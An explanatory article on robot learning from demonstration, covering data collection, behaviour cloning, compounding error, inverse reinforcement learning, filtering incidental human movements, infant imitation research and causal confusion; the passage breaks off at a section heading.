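# Learning from demonstration in robots: the correspondence problem and filtering out irrelevant human behaviour

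## How a robot learns from a human demonstration

Imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration, is a set of methods for teaching a robot a task through examples instead of a hand-written program. A person, called the demonstrator, performs the task while sensors record it. A learning algorithm then uses these recordings, called demonstrations, to produce a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The policy is now usually a neural network.

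A demonstration narrows a robot's search for the right actions to a small region worth exploring. *Is Imitation Learning the Route to Humanoid Robots?* (Schaal, 1999) gives the example of a humanoid with 30 joints. If each joint accepts only three commands (forward, backward, nothing), the robot has 3³⁰ possible actions at every instant, which is more than 10¹⁴ and too many to cover by trial and error. However, a demonstration also includes much that is irrelevant to the task, and the demonstrator usually performs it with their own body, not the robot's.

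Breazeal and Scassellati, in *Challenges in Building Robots That Imitate People*, illustrate both problems with a man opening a glass jar. He sets the jar on a table near the robot and rubs his hands together. Then he holds the jar still with one hand and starts twisting the lid with the other. He stops to wipe his brow and check on the robot, then continues. The robot then has to do the same, which raises four questions: when to imitate, what to imitate, how to map the man's actions to its own body, and how to judge whether it has succeeded.

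A robot that operates among people has to decide when to learn from a demonstration, since it might, for example, need to recharge its batteries first. Most current systems don't have to make this decision because engineers choose the recordings in advance.

Deciding what to imitate is harder. Breazeal and Scassellati sort the man's movements by their role. Twisting his hand and moving his elbow are part of the task, turning his head towards the robot is part of the teaching, and wiping his brow is part of neither. A robot learning only the task has to discard the last two as incidental behaviour, meaning anything the demonstrator does that the task does not need. Even within the task, some features matter more than others, since the motion of the hand is critical to getting the lid off and the man's posture is not. The raw stream of images does not label any of these differences.

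Mapping raises the correspondence problem, which is how to find actions for one body that match the behaviour of a different body in some chosen respect. Success is also hard to judge. A robot might rotate the lid but leave it on the jar, pull the lid off without twisting, or smash the jar. Whether any of these counts as success depends on what the man was trying to do, which the recording does not contain either.

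They made the problem manageable by assuming that the teacher wants to help and that the robot is built like a person. A later review by Breazeal and Scassellati (2002) kept the human-like body and reduced the list to two questions, what to imitate and how to map it. Much of today's laboratory work has dropped the human-like body, and a single arm with a two-finger gripper has no second hand to hold the jar.

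### Recording the demonstration

How much of each difficulty reaches the learner depends heavily on how the engineer records the data.

The most direct method is kinesthetic teaching, in which the demonstrator pushes the robot's arm through the task while the motors only cancel the arm's weight. The recorded motion therefore already fits the robot's body, including its joint limits. But because a human hand moved the arm, the log contains positions and no motor commands to use as actions. To obtain actions, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, reset the scene after each demonstration and had the robot replay it, taking the difference between the recorded pose and the robot's current pose as the action at each moment. This works in free space but fails when the task needs force, because pressing hard on a pump and resting a hand on it can produce nearly the same recorded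 positions. For a task of pressing a sanitizer dispenser, they had to feed the errors from the first replay into a second one, which doubled the replay time. They regard recording the forces as the principled remedy, but *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022) reports that the demonstrator's pushing made the force readings unusable for learning.

In teleoperation, the demonstrator controls the robot with a joystick, a 3D mouse, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm of the same build. The observations come from the robot's own cameras and joints, and the log records the commands that moved it. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, therefore rates the embodiment gap of such data as "none". The term refers to the differences in appearance, motion and physical ability between human data and an action the robot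 can execute.

That rating is fair for the data but a little generous about the process, because the demonstrator still has to work out on the spot how to do with a gripper what they would normally do with two hands. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rehearse the tasks single-handed before they touched the robot. People adapt imperfectly, and Li and colleagues model this by treating every recorded action as a version of the person's intended action, distorted in a way specific to the device. Teleoperation therefore removes most of the mismatch between bodies but adds a new source of incidental behaviour. Joystick-style controllers, for instance, make straight lines easy, so joystick data will tend to contain straight lines that the task doesn't require.

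How much the teaching method matters in practice is not settled. Vanc and colleagues had eight people teach three tasks by hand guiding, joystick and hand gestures, then replayed the 168 recordings, most of them at least three times. For picking up a peg from above, joystick recordings succeeded most often, at 99.2% against 88.0% for hand guiding. For touching a measuring point with a probe, hand guiding led with 83.0%, against 80.3% for the joystick and 72.2% for gestures. Hand guiding also led for wrapping a cable, with 58.1% against 53.1% for the joystick and 48.8% for gestures. With only eight people, the gaps of three to five points between hand guiding and joystick on the last two tasks do not prove much. The difference in effort is clearer, since a cable demonstration took about 24 seconds by hand and about a minute by joystick. The study tested only whether a recording works when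 the robot plays it back, which is a weaker test than whether a policy can learn from it.

Li and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations per method and task, all from one demonstrator, and tested each policy in 20 trials. Hand-guided data produced the best policies for opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but did worse than teleoperated data on the dispenser task, where force matters. The twelve people in their user study mostly found hand guiding more intuitive but preferred teleoperation for collecting a large dataset, because pushing the arm is tiring and every hand-guided demonstration needs a replay. Combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with many from a virtual-reality controller beat either source alone by 20% on average. The ranking of methods could easily change with more demonstrators and trials.

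Both methods need a robot for every hour of data. AgiBot World, one of the large teleoperated collections in Pei's survey, used 100 robots to gather 2,976 hours. Hand-held grippers and gloves let people record demonstrations without a robot. The demonstrator does the task directly, either holding a gripper like the robot's, with a camera mounted where the robot's camera will be, or wearing a glove that tracks the fingers. Collectors using a glove system named DexWild recorded 9,290 demonstrations in 93 environments at 4.6 times the speed of teleoperation. Part of the correspondence problem returns, since a human arm and fingers can do things the robot's cannot. Designers use hardware to reduce this mismatch. In the RealDexUMI system, the demonstrator wears the same hand that the robot will later use, and the resulting policies succeeded in 88.75% of trials over eight tasks, or 70% without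 the touch sensors. The drawback is that the dataset is tied to one design of hand.

Plain video, mostly from head-mounted cameras, is the cheapest source of demonstrations per hour and the largest (the EgoScale project used 20,854 hours), but it leaves the full mismatch between human and robot. The images show a human hand, the motion is that of human joints, and there is no record of commands or forces. Before a robot can use the video, engineers have to reconstruct the hand in three dimensions and compute robot joint positions that reproduce its motion as closely as the robot's limits allow, a step called retargeting. They often also paint the human hand out of the images and correct the motion in a physics simulator.

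Video also keeps all of the demonstrator's incidental behaviour. A camera worn by the man with the jar would record the brow wipe, the hand rubbing and the glance, whereas a teleoperation log would show only a pause when he let go of the controller to wipe his brow.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy is to treat them as a prediction exercise: given what the robot observed at this moment, which action did the demonstrator take? This is behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write its most basic form as a search for the policy π that minimises

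L(π) = Σᵢ (1/H) Σₕ 1[ π(xᵢₕ) ≠ aᵢₕ ]

Here i indexes the demonstrations and h the H steps of each, xᵢₕ is the observation at that step, and aᵢₕ is the action the demonstrator took. The bracket equals 1 when the policy would have chosen a different action and 0 otherwise. A robot arm's actions are continuous quantities, so exact agreement almost never happens, and practitioners instead use a distance such as the squared difference.

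This formula does not measure whether the lid comes off the jar. It gives every step the same weight, so three seconds of brow-wiping count as much as three seconds of unscrewing, and a policy that reproduced only the unscrewing would score worse than one that reproduced both. Even a policy with a good score may rely on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it, a failure known as causal confusion.

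Current policies differ from the basic formula mainly in that they predict a chunk of future actions instead of one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the network takes two camera images and the robot's joint readings and predicts 16 consecutive actions. The robot executes the first 8, and then the network predicts again. Each action specifies a desired change in the pose of the end effector (the part that touches objects, here a gripper) and whether the gripper should be open or closed.

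The other change concerns disagreement among demonstrations. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that minimises squared error learns the average, which goes straight into the obstacle. A diffusion policy can represent both routes. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to a recorded chunk of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy chunk, the observation and the noise level k:

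L(θ) = ‖ ε − f(s, a + ε, k) ‖²

where s is the observation, a the recorded chunk, ε the noise and f the network with parameters θ. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the network's estimate of it a little at a time, until a usable chunk remains. Flow matching is a close relative in which the network learns a velocity that carries random noise to an action. Both are still behaviour cloning, in that the training target is whatever the demonstrator did.

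The same is mostly true of the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Pei defines it as a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) with an action decoder attached. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "open the jar" and outputs robot actions. The instruction gives the model a hint about the goal that the older policies lacked, and the earlier training on images and text presumably helps it recognise jars. But when engineers train the action decoder on demonstrations, it has to predict all the recorded actions, including the brow-wipe.

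### Compounding error

Cloning has a second weakness, even when the demonstrator does nothing superfluous. The policy learns from situations the demonstrator encountered. Once it runs on its own, its actions affect what it observes next, so a small mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a cloned policy can do than the demonstrator. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's situations, the task lasts T steps, and each step that goes wrong adds a penalty of at most 1. The policy can make its first error at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. In the worst case, every step after that error also goes wrong, for a penalty of up to T. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most T²ε. With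 an error rate of 0.001, this bound is 2.5 for a 50-step task and 250 for a 500-step task, equivalent to half the steps going wrong.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
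2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the data include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The bound falls to uTε plus a constant, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the constant left out, the bound in the 50-step example falls from 2.5 to 0.05.

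That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The constant could well be larger than 0.05, and the ε in the new bound is the error of the best available policy on the learner's own, messier situations, which may exceed the error on clean demonstrations. The factor u matters most. It stays small if the demonstrator can correct a mistake within a few steps, but if the jar has rolled off the table and broken, no later action helps, so u can grow to the order of T and the bound becomes quadratic again.

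Experiments in two video games show the effect. In a racing game where the kart could fall off the track, a policy cloned from a human driver did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and none of them showed how to recover. The DAgger policy stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned controller kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so its data contained no examples of standing right next to one.

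Asking a person to label thousands of situations after the fact is awkward with a physical robot, so the person often takes over when the policy goes wrong instead. Pei describes Hand-in-the-Loop, a system for robot hands that blends the person's commands with the policy's to avoid a jerk at the handover. Policies trained on corrections collected this way outperformed those trained on ordinary teleoperation data by 19%.

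Theorists have since disputed how bad plain cloning is. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth comes partly from the choice of loss. If the algorithm minimises the logarithmic loss (which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the action the demonstrator took) and uses one set of parameters for all time steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the length of the task for a deterministic demonstrator. They also prove that DAgger-style questioning cannot do better without further assumptions. For demonstrators who act with some randomness, growth is still quadratic in the worst case. The main results also assume that the class of policies the algorithm can choose from contains the demonstrator's own. That seems doubtful for people. A man who wipes his brow because he feels hot is acting on a sensation that no camera records, and a policy that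 takes only images as input may be unable to represent his rule.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion for robots. The favourable results depend on matching the demonstrator's actions in a very strict sense, which is feasible for discrete choices such as words or button presses but not for a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions. The paper constructs systems in which disturbances die out on their own and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and proves that any smooth, deterministic imitator can still accumulate error exponentially in the length of the task. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands ended up better than every learned policy. These systems were built as worst cases and do not predict how a typical arm will behave. The paper also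 offers an explanation of why today's policies do as well as they do. Action chunks and diffusion policies fall outside the class that the theorem covers, and both reduced the error in the simulation, chunking most of all. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also finds that chunking makes the learned behaviour more stable. A rough intuition is that a robot which executes 8 actions per prediction makes only 7 decisions in a 50-step task, so it has far fewer occasions to react to its own errors, but it also reacts late if the lid slips.

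The choice of training data can also keep errors from exploding. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids this problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path. Work on exploratory data collection produces that spread by adding noise to the demonstrator's actions, without repeatedly questioning the demonstrator. Vanc and colleagues found that recordings with hesitation and repeated reorientation replayed less reliably, which suggests removing such passages. But this could also remove fumbles followed by corrections, which are among the few places where a demonstration shows how to recover. Li and colleagues found that consistent actions and diverse situations were both associated with better data.

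### Copying the aim and not the motion

The methods described so far copy what the demonstrator did. A robot can instead work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and find its own way to achieve it. The 2002 review by Breazeal and Scassellati describes the behavioural version of this, goal emulation, in which the observer produces the same end result by a different movement.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the main mathematical method for inferring a demonstrator's goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores states or actions to represent an agent's goal, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. In outline, the algorithm proposes a reward function, computes the best behaviour under it, compares this with the demonstrations, and adjusts the function until the demonstrated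 behaviour looks like a good choice. The robot then optimises the inferred reward with whatever body it has. One motive for IRL is that people can often describe a task easily but struggle to write a reward function that represents it reliably. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) cites autonomous helicopter flight as an early success, in which researchers used pilots' demonstrations to learn the helicopter's dynamics and infer rewards, and significantly improved its performance.

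This approach looks right for the jar. A reward for "lid off, jar intact" doesn't depend on what the man does with his brow or elbows, so a one-armed robot could earn it by clamping the jar in a vice. But somebody has to decide which quantities the reward function may depend on, and that is still a decision about what to imitate. If the reward can depend only on the lid, the robot could earn it even by smashing the jar. If it can also depend on the path of the hand, the algorithm may infer a reward for wiping the brow.

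In its standard form, the method also requires solving a new reinforcement-learning problem for each guess at the reward, with all the exploration that the demonstration was supposed to spare the robot. The robot cannot simply skip this practice, because Simchowitz and colleagues show that their exponential lower bound also applies to inverse reinforcement learning when the learner has no further interaction with its environment.

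## How a learner decides which parts of a demonstration matter

A single recording of the man opening the jar fits many rules. He may be showing how to take a lid off, how to take it off with the right hand, or how to take it off while pausing halfway to wipe his brow. Each of these matches everything in the recording, so no algorithm can choose between them from the recording alone. The learner needs more evidence, which can come from further demonstrations, signals from the demonstrator, knowledge of goals and causes, or language.

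### What stays the same across demonstrations

If the man opens several jars, the parts he repeats exactly are probably necessary and the rest probably aren't. Calinon, Guenter and Billard turned this idea into a method in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*. They guided a small humanoid's arms through each task four to seven times. The robot recorded nine joint angles, the position of each hand in the room, the position of each hand relative to the object's starting point, and whether each hand was open or closed.

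Two steps prepare the data. Principal component analysis replaces the logged positions and angles with fewer combined variables that keep at least 98% of the variance. Dynamic time warping then stretches and compresses each recording in time to line up corresponding moments, since a slow demonstration would otherwise differ from a quick one at every time step.

Next, the algorithm fits a Gaussian mixture model to the aligned recordings. For a single variable, such as the height x of a hand at time t, the model is

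p(t, x) = Σₖ πₖ N(t, x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each Gaussian N is an elliptical cloud of points that covers one stretch of the movement, with a centre μₖ, a covariance matrix Σₖ that gives its width and tilt, and a share πₖ of the data. An iterative procedure adjusts the clouds to make the recorded points as probable as possible. Adding clouds improves the fit, so the method also penalises every extra parameter. In the experiments, it selected four to seven clouds for the continuous variables.

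Gaussian mixture regression then extracts a typical movement from the clouds. At time t, cloud k predicts a height x̂ₖ and leaves a variance s²ₖ around it:

x̂ₖ(t) = μₓₖ + (cₖ / vₖ)(t − μₜₖ)

s²ₖ = σ²ₖ − c²ₖ / vₖ

Here μₓₖ and μₜₖ are the cloud's mean height and mean time, σ²ₖ and vₖ are its variances in height and time, and cₖ is the covariance between the two. The first line is an ordinary straight-line fit within one cloud. To get a smooth curve, the method blends the clouds with weights βₖ(t), which sum to 1 and are largest for the clouds closest in time:

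x̂(t) = Σₖ βₖ(t) x̂ₖ(t)

s²(t) = Σₖ βₖ(t)² s²ₖ

The last step uses the variances as a measure of importance. For any movement the robot might make, the method computes a cost. Leaving out the correlations between variables, which the full version includes, the cost at each moment is

H = Σ (x − x̂)² / s²

with the sum running over all the variables. A deviation is expensive where the demonstrations agreed and cheap where they differed. The robot then solves for the joint movements with the lowest cost, given what its arms can do and where the object is now.

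In one experiment, the robot had to grasp a bucket with both hands and put it down at a fixed spot. Over seven demonstrations, the distance between the hands and the bucket hardly varied during steps 30 to 50 of 100, when the hands took hold, and the hands' position in the room hardly varied at the end. The method therefore gave weight to the grip first and the destination later, although nobody had programmed either goal. The robot also adapted to small changes in the object's position in two other tasks, moving a chess queen two squares forward and bringing a sugar lump to its mouth. These results show that the method can work, but Calinon and colleagues give no success rates.

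### Ten jars

An invented example shows where the method succeeds and where it fails. The man opens ten jars while the learner tracks the height of his right hand above the table. He rubs his hands together before opening each jar, and he wipes his brow during two of the ten demonstrations, both times at the same point in the task. For simplicity, the example uses one cloud for each moment and adds an ordinary scatter of 1 cm to every height.

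| Moment | Hand height in the ten recordings | Mean | Variance (cm²) | Weight (1 / variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbing hands | 30 cm in all ten | 30 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Reaching for the jar | scattered around 20 cm | 20 cm | 100 | 0.01 |
| Unscrewing, nobody wiping | 15 cm in all ten | 15 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Unscrewing, during the two wipes | 15 cm in eight, 65 cm in two | 25 cm | 401 | 0.0025 |

Averaging removes most of the brow wipe. The robot's hand never rises to 65 cm, and the weight on its height at that moment is about 400 times lower than during ordinary unscrewing. But a fifth of the wipe remains in the mean, so the mean height is 10 cm above the lid. The low weight doesn't correct this, because it only lets other variables override the height where they conflict with it, and those variables also contain a fifth of the wipe. With one wipe in a hundred jars, the error would be half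 a centimetre, so averaging handles rare interruptions well but not fairly common ones.

A more flexible model could do worse if it fitted one cloud to the wipes and another to the unscrewing, because the blended variance would leave out the distance between their centres. The method could then assign high importance to a height between lid and brow where the man's hand never was. A diffusion policy can represent alternatives without averaging them, so it would avoid that error, but it might wipe a non-existent brow in about a fifth of its runs.

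The hand rub is harder to filter out. It appears at the same height in all ten recordings, so the learner gives it the same weight as the grip on the lid. Recording the same man opening an eleventh jar wouldn't change that, but adding a second demonstrator who doesn't rub his hands would.

The demonstrations also have to vary in the right respects, such as where the jar stands. Suppose the robot finds the jar 10 cm to the right of its average position in the demonstrations. Copying the man's hand position in the room would put the robot's hand at x = 0, and copying his hand position relative to the jar would put it at x = 10. If he had moved the jar between demonstrations, so that his hand position had a variance of 25 in the room and 1 relative to the jar, the robot would minimise (x − 10)² + x²/25, which is lowest at 9.6 cm. If he had always put the jar in the same place, both variances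 would be 1 and the robot would reach for a point 5 cm short of the jar.

Calinon and colleagues recognise this dependence on the teacher. They write that an expert deliberately explores the variations a task allows, while a naive user may repeat it the same way every time. All their demonstrations came from an expert, so their results probably overstate how well the method works. Even an expert shows only some of the ways to fulfil a task, as Guenter, Hersch and colleagues (2007) point out in *Reinforcement learning for imitating constrained reaching movements*. Low variance can therefore mean either that the task requires a movement or that nobody thought of doing it differently.

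The result also depends on the engineers' choices. They decided in advance to compute the hand's position relative to the object, and without that variable the grip on the bucket would have looked far less consistent. The compression step also assumes that important information lies in large movements, so a small but essential twist that contributes less than 2% of the spread could be lost before the method compares the demonstrations.

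### Gaze and teaching signals

A demonstrator who wants to teach usually gives signals beyond the movement itself. Breazeal and Scassellati propose that robots use these signals, beginning with where the person looks. A man unscrewing a lid will naturally look at the lid as he grasps it and at his hand as he twists. A robot that pointed its cameras wherever he was looking would therefore attend to the right things at the right moments, without needing a model of his intentions.

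Gaze would probably help with the brow wipe, because the man is looking at the robot rather than the jar at the time. It might not help with the hand rub if he is already looking at the jar. In many cultures, speakers look away while talking and return to eye contact at the end of a turn, so a robot that assumed every glance was about the task would learn from the wrong ones.

The teacher's response to the robot's attempts is further evidence of what matters. Smiles, frowns, nods and tone of voice indicate whether an attempt succeeded. The teacher then typically demonstrates again and exaggerates the part that went wrong. If the teacher twists the wrist further the second time, the change indicates that the twist matters, but the variance method would give the twist less weight because it weights features by their consistency. Behaviour cloning would make a different mistake and copy the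 exaggeration.

Breazeal and Scassellati had built only some of this. Their attention system scored camera images for motion, colour and faces, and weighted the scores according to the robot's current goal. With a face and a brightly coloured toy in view, the robot looked at the face 80% of the time when its goal was to seek people and 5% when its goal was to avoid them. The system could not yet work out what a person was looking at. Calinon and colleagues, who had also experimented with social cues, thought robot sensors were too crude to detect the subtle ones and considered statistics over repeated demonstrations more robust. That objection is weaker for gaze today, because newer methods such as GABRIL train policies with recordings of where the demonstrator looked.

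### Goals and constraints

An observer who knows what the demonstrator wants can judge whether each movement helps achieve it. Children seem to start doing something like this in their second year. *The Robot in the Crib* (Demiris and Meltzoff, 2008) describes an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to complete an action. The children produced the result the adult had intended, which they had never seen, rather than copying the failed movements. Infants of about a year or younger seem to fail at this.

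The same paper describes HAMMER, a robot architecture that tests guesses about what a demonstrator is doing. For each action the robot knows, a controller computes the commands the robot would issue if it were performing that action in the demonstrator's position, and a predictor computes what would happen next. The robot runs all of these pairs during the demonstration without moving. It compares each prediction with the demonstrator's actual next state, then raises its confidence in the corresponding action if the two are close and lowers it if they are not. At the end, it selects the action with the highest confidence.

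A robot that already knew how to unscrew and wipe could use this to tell the two actions apart. But to recognise that wiping doesn't help remove the lid, it would also need some model of how lids come off.

Even when a learner knows what a demonstrator is trying to do, it may not know why they chose an odd way of doing it. The standard experiment on this uses a lamp that lights up when pressed. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, revisits the best-known version, which two of them ran with Harold Bekkering in 2002. An adult pressed the lamp with her forehead while 14-month-old infants watched. For some infants, her hands lay free on the table. For others, she was holding a blanket around herself, supposedly because she was cold. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen her with free hands tried pressing the lamp with their heads, compared with 3 of the 14 who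 had seen her holding the blanket.

The researchers concluded that infants take constraints into account. An adult whose hands are full has no choice but to use her head, so the head is incidental. If her hands are free, she must have some reason for using her head. Robots could use the same reasoning. If the man pressed the jar against his chest because he was holding a phone in his other hand, a robot with two free grippers could skip that step.

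Later experiments cast much more doubt on this interpretation of the infants' behaviour. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected that an adult wrapped in a blanket simply distracts infants. They tested 58 infants and first reproduced the original difference, with 10 of 14 copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. In a third group, the adult wore the blanket through a five-minute warm-up so that the infants could get used to it. Although her hands were still occupied, 11 of 15 infants copied her, which is hard to explain if infants were reasoning about constraints. The converse test was less conclusive. When the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table as a distraction, 8 of 15 infants copied her, which did not differ reliably from either of the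 original groups.

Another rival explanation is that infants may copy the head touch more readily when the adult's posture matches theirs, since they put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the results supporting this explanation can be explained in other ways. Also, the infants who had got used to the blanket copied an adult whose posture did not match theirs.

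Király and colleagues now also reject the original explanation in its simple form. They call it practically unfalsifiable, because both copying and not copying would count as signs of rational thought. In a new experiment with 69 infants, they varied whether the adult addressed the infant. When she made eye contact and called the infant by name, 11 of 17 infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free, and 4 of 17 if they had been occupied. When she performed the same action without acknowledging the infant, the difference disappeared. The researchers propose that infants treat a demonstration addressed to them as a lesson, and so learn the unusual method even though they can see an easier one.

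The details suggest that these infants were learning something more abstract than a movement. They all pressed the lamp by hand first, which always lit it. Of the 28 who then used their heads, only three began with the forehead, as the adult had done, and ten began with the mouth. In a second experiment, the adult stopped 2 cm short of the lamp, so it never lit up, and far fewer infants copied her despite the eye contact. Apparently infants need to see an action produce a result before they consider it a method worth learning.

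But the basic effect is also unreliable. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) did not find it in 63 children. The head touch was copied by 12 of 26 children when the adult's hands were visible and by 17 of 37 when a blanket covered them. The adults in this study did not shiver or mention being cold, so the children had less reason to see the blanket as a constraint. Most of these comparisons depend on a few infants. In the experiment by Király and colleagues, the adult who ignored the infant also stood twice as far away. Eye contact and a visible result look like useful cues for a robot, but the infant studies do not establish a method for reasoning about constraints.

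### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy a step even when they can see that it has no effect. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children watched a demonstrator use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of the actions did not help to release the reward, but an observer could see this only when the box was clear. The chimpanzees tended to copy the whole sequence when the box was opaque and to drop the useless actions when it was clear. The children copied the useless actions in both cases.

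The chimpanzees did better at filtering out irrelevant behaviour. But poking a stick into a hole comes naturally to a chimpanzee, so they may have learned only where to apply the tool. Psychologists, including Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), call the children's behaviour overimitation. In an extreme case mentioned in *The direct perception hypothesis*, a three-year-old twisted a pin 161 times although twisting it did nothing. Adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

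Researchers disagree about whether overimitation, the copying of unnecessary actions, is a mistake. On the causal account, children assume that whatever an adult does on purpose must be necessary. In a strong version, the automatic coding hypothesis, they can't help encoding each deliberate action as a cause of the result. In a milder version, they copy everything at first and drop the unnecessary parts with experience. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that children and adults overimitated even when they did not know they were in an experiment and did not interact with the person they copied. This finding fits indiscriminate copying better than a wish to please someone.

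The rival view is that people copy useless steps because they see them as the conventional way to do something. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* tested this with familiar objects whose workings the children already understood. If overimitation came from mistaken beliefs about causes, there should have been little of it, and it should have declined with age. But 62% of the children copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children overimitated more. Children who copied an action also rated it sillier afterwards than did children who left it out, which is hard to explain if they thought it was necessary. Király and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kenward (2012), in which preschoolers copied actions they had already discovered were unnecessary, apparently because they took them to be norms.

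The two accounts may both be right, but at different stages of learning a task. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied friendly and unfriendly demonstrators equally at first, and began to prefer the friendly ones once they knew that the task had more than one solution. Children may therefore copy almost automatically at first, then mainly for social reasons once they see that they have a choice.

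The dispute affects what a robot designer should count as "irrelevant", because an action is relevant or irrelevant only with respect to a goal. Clinking glasses contributes nothing to drinking, and eating with cutlery is harder than eating with one's hands, but a robot that laid the table without forks would have done the job wrong. The man's hand rub is incidental if the goal is to get the lid off, but it could be the point if he is demonstrating a ceremony that happens to involve a jar. A robot cannot tell these cases apart by measuring the movement alone.

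Where the goal is purely physical, a robot can test a step by leaving it out. It could skip the hand rub, try the jar and see whether the lid still comes off. This is roughly how copying everything and refining later works. It can correct a habit that appears in all ten demonstrations, which averaging them cannot. However, each test takes robot time, and some steps are dangerous to omit. Nor can this method identify steps that matter only by convention, such as setting out forks, because the food still arrives without them.

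Whenever the important event is hidden, a robot that relies instead on its existing causal knowledge cannot see which actions matter, like the chimpanzee with the opaque box. For example, pressing down on a childproof cap before turning it looks like a pointless pause on video.

### What an instruction adds

Language can supply part of the missing goal. Calinon and colleagues noted that speech is more explicit than most social cues. An instruction such as "open the jar", which vision-language-action models already receive, names both the object and the result. A person can also narrate individual steps or explain that a detail, such as placing the fork on the left, is a convention, which a robot could not tell from watching alone.

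Labelling each demonstration with an instruction lets a learner compare behaviour across tasks. Suppose a man records ten demonstrations each of opening a jar, folding a towel and pouring water, and rubs his hands before all thirty. The rubbing appears under all three instructions, while the twisting appears only with the jar, so the rubbing looks like a habit of his. An algorithm could use that difference to discount the rubbing. With only the jar recordings, the rubbing would look like part of the task, because he does it every time.

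Plain behaviour cloning does not decide which parts of a demonstration matter. If a demonstrator rubs their hands together before each of three tasks, the recording shows a hand rub under all three instructions, so the policy learns to rub its grippers together before every task. Labelling each demonstration with its instruction helps only if the training method is designed to use the contrast between tasks.

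A vision-language model could in principle also supply outside knowledge. If asked which steps opening a jar requires, it would presumably list gripping and twisting and leave out the hand rub, because written descriptions of the task do. Relying on typical descriptions is risky when the case is unusual. If a particular lid sticks unless someone first taps it on the table, a filter built on the usual description would remove the tap, even though the jar won't open without it.

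## Causal confusion: policies that respond to the wrong cue

Filtering out the brow wipe helps a robot decide which actions to copy. The robot also has to learn when to take them, which depends on what the demonstrator was responding to. A recording shows everything in view when the man began to twist the lid, and any of it could appear to be the cue he acted on. Causal confusion occurs when a policy learns to respond to the wrong cue.

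*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is a nearly perfect sign of braking, so the network can predict braking without using the part of the image that shows a pedestrian in the road. When the network drives on its own, it fails to brake, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. An identical network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out drives well.

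The diagram below shows what causes what. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and t is the current frame.

```
pedestrian(t−1) ────→ pedestrian(t) ────→ braking(t)
      │
      ↓
 braking(t−1) ──────→ light(t)
```

The light and the braking occur together because the pedestrian's presence one frame earlier affects both, not because the light causes the braking. If she was in the road then, the driver braked and the light came on. She is probably still there now, so he is still braking. A shared cause of this kind is called a confounder. Once a policy that relies on the light takes over, its braking depends only on the light, which depends only on its own previous braking, so the pedestrian no longer has any influence.

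Suppose the driver does the same thing as in the previous frame 95% of the time, so over 1,000 frames he switches between braking and not braking about 50 times. A policy that simply repeats the last action would predict about 950 frames correctly and miss every switch. If it sets off without braking, it never brakes. Another policy that watches the pedestrians but misjudges 8% of the frames would score 92%, so an engineer who compared the two on recordings not used in training would pick the one that never brakes. Doubling the camera's frame rate raises the score for repeating the last action to 97.5%, because the same 50 switches are spread over 2,000 frames.

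Here the policy has learned the wrong rule, whereas compounding error can affect even a policy that has learned roughly the right one. More recordings of the same kind may not reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in those too.

### How extra information made policies worse

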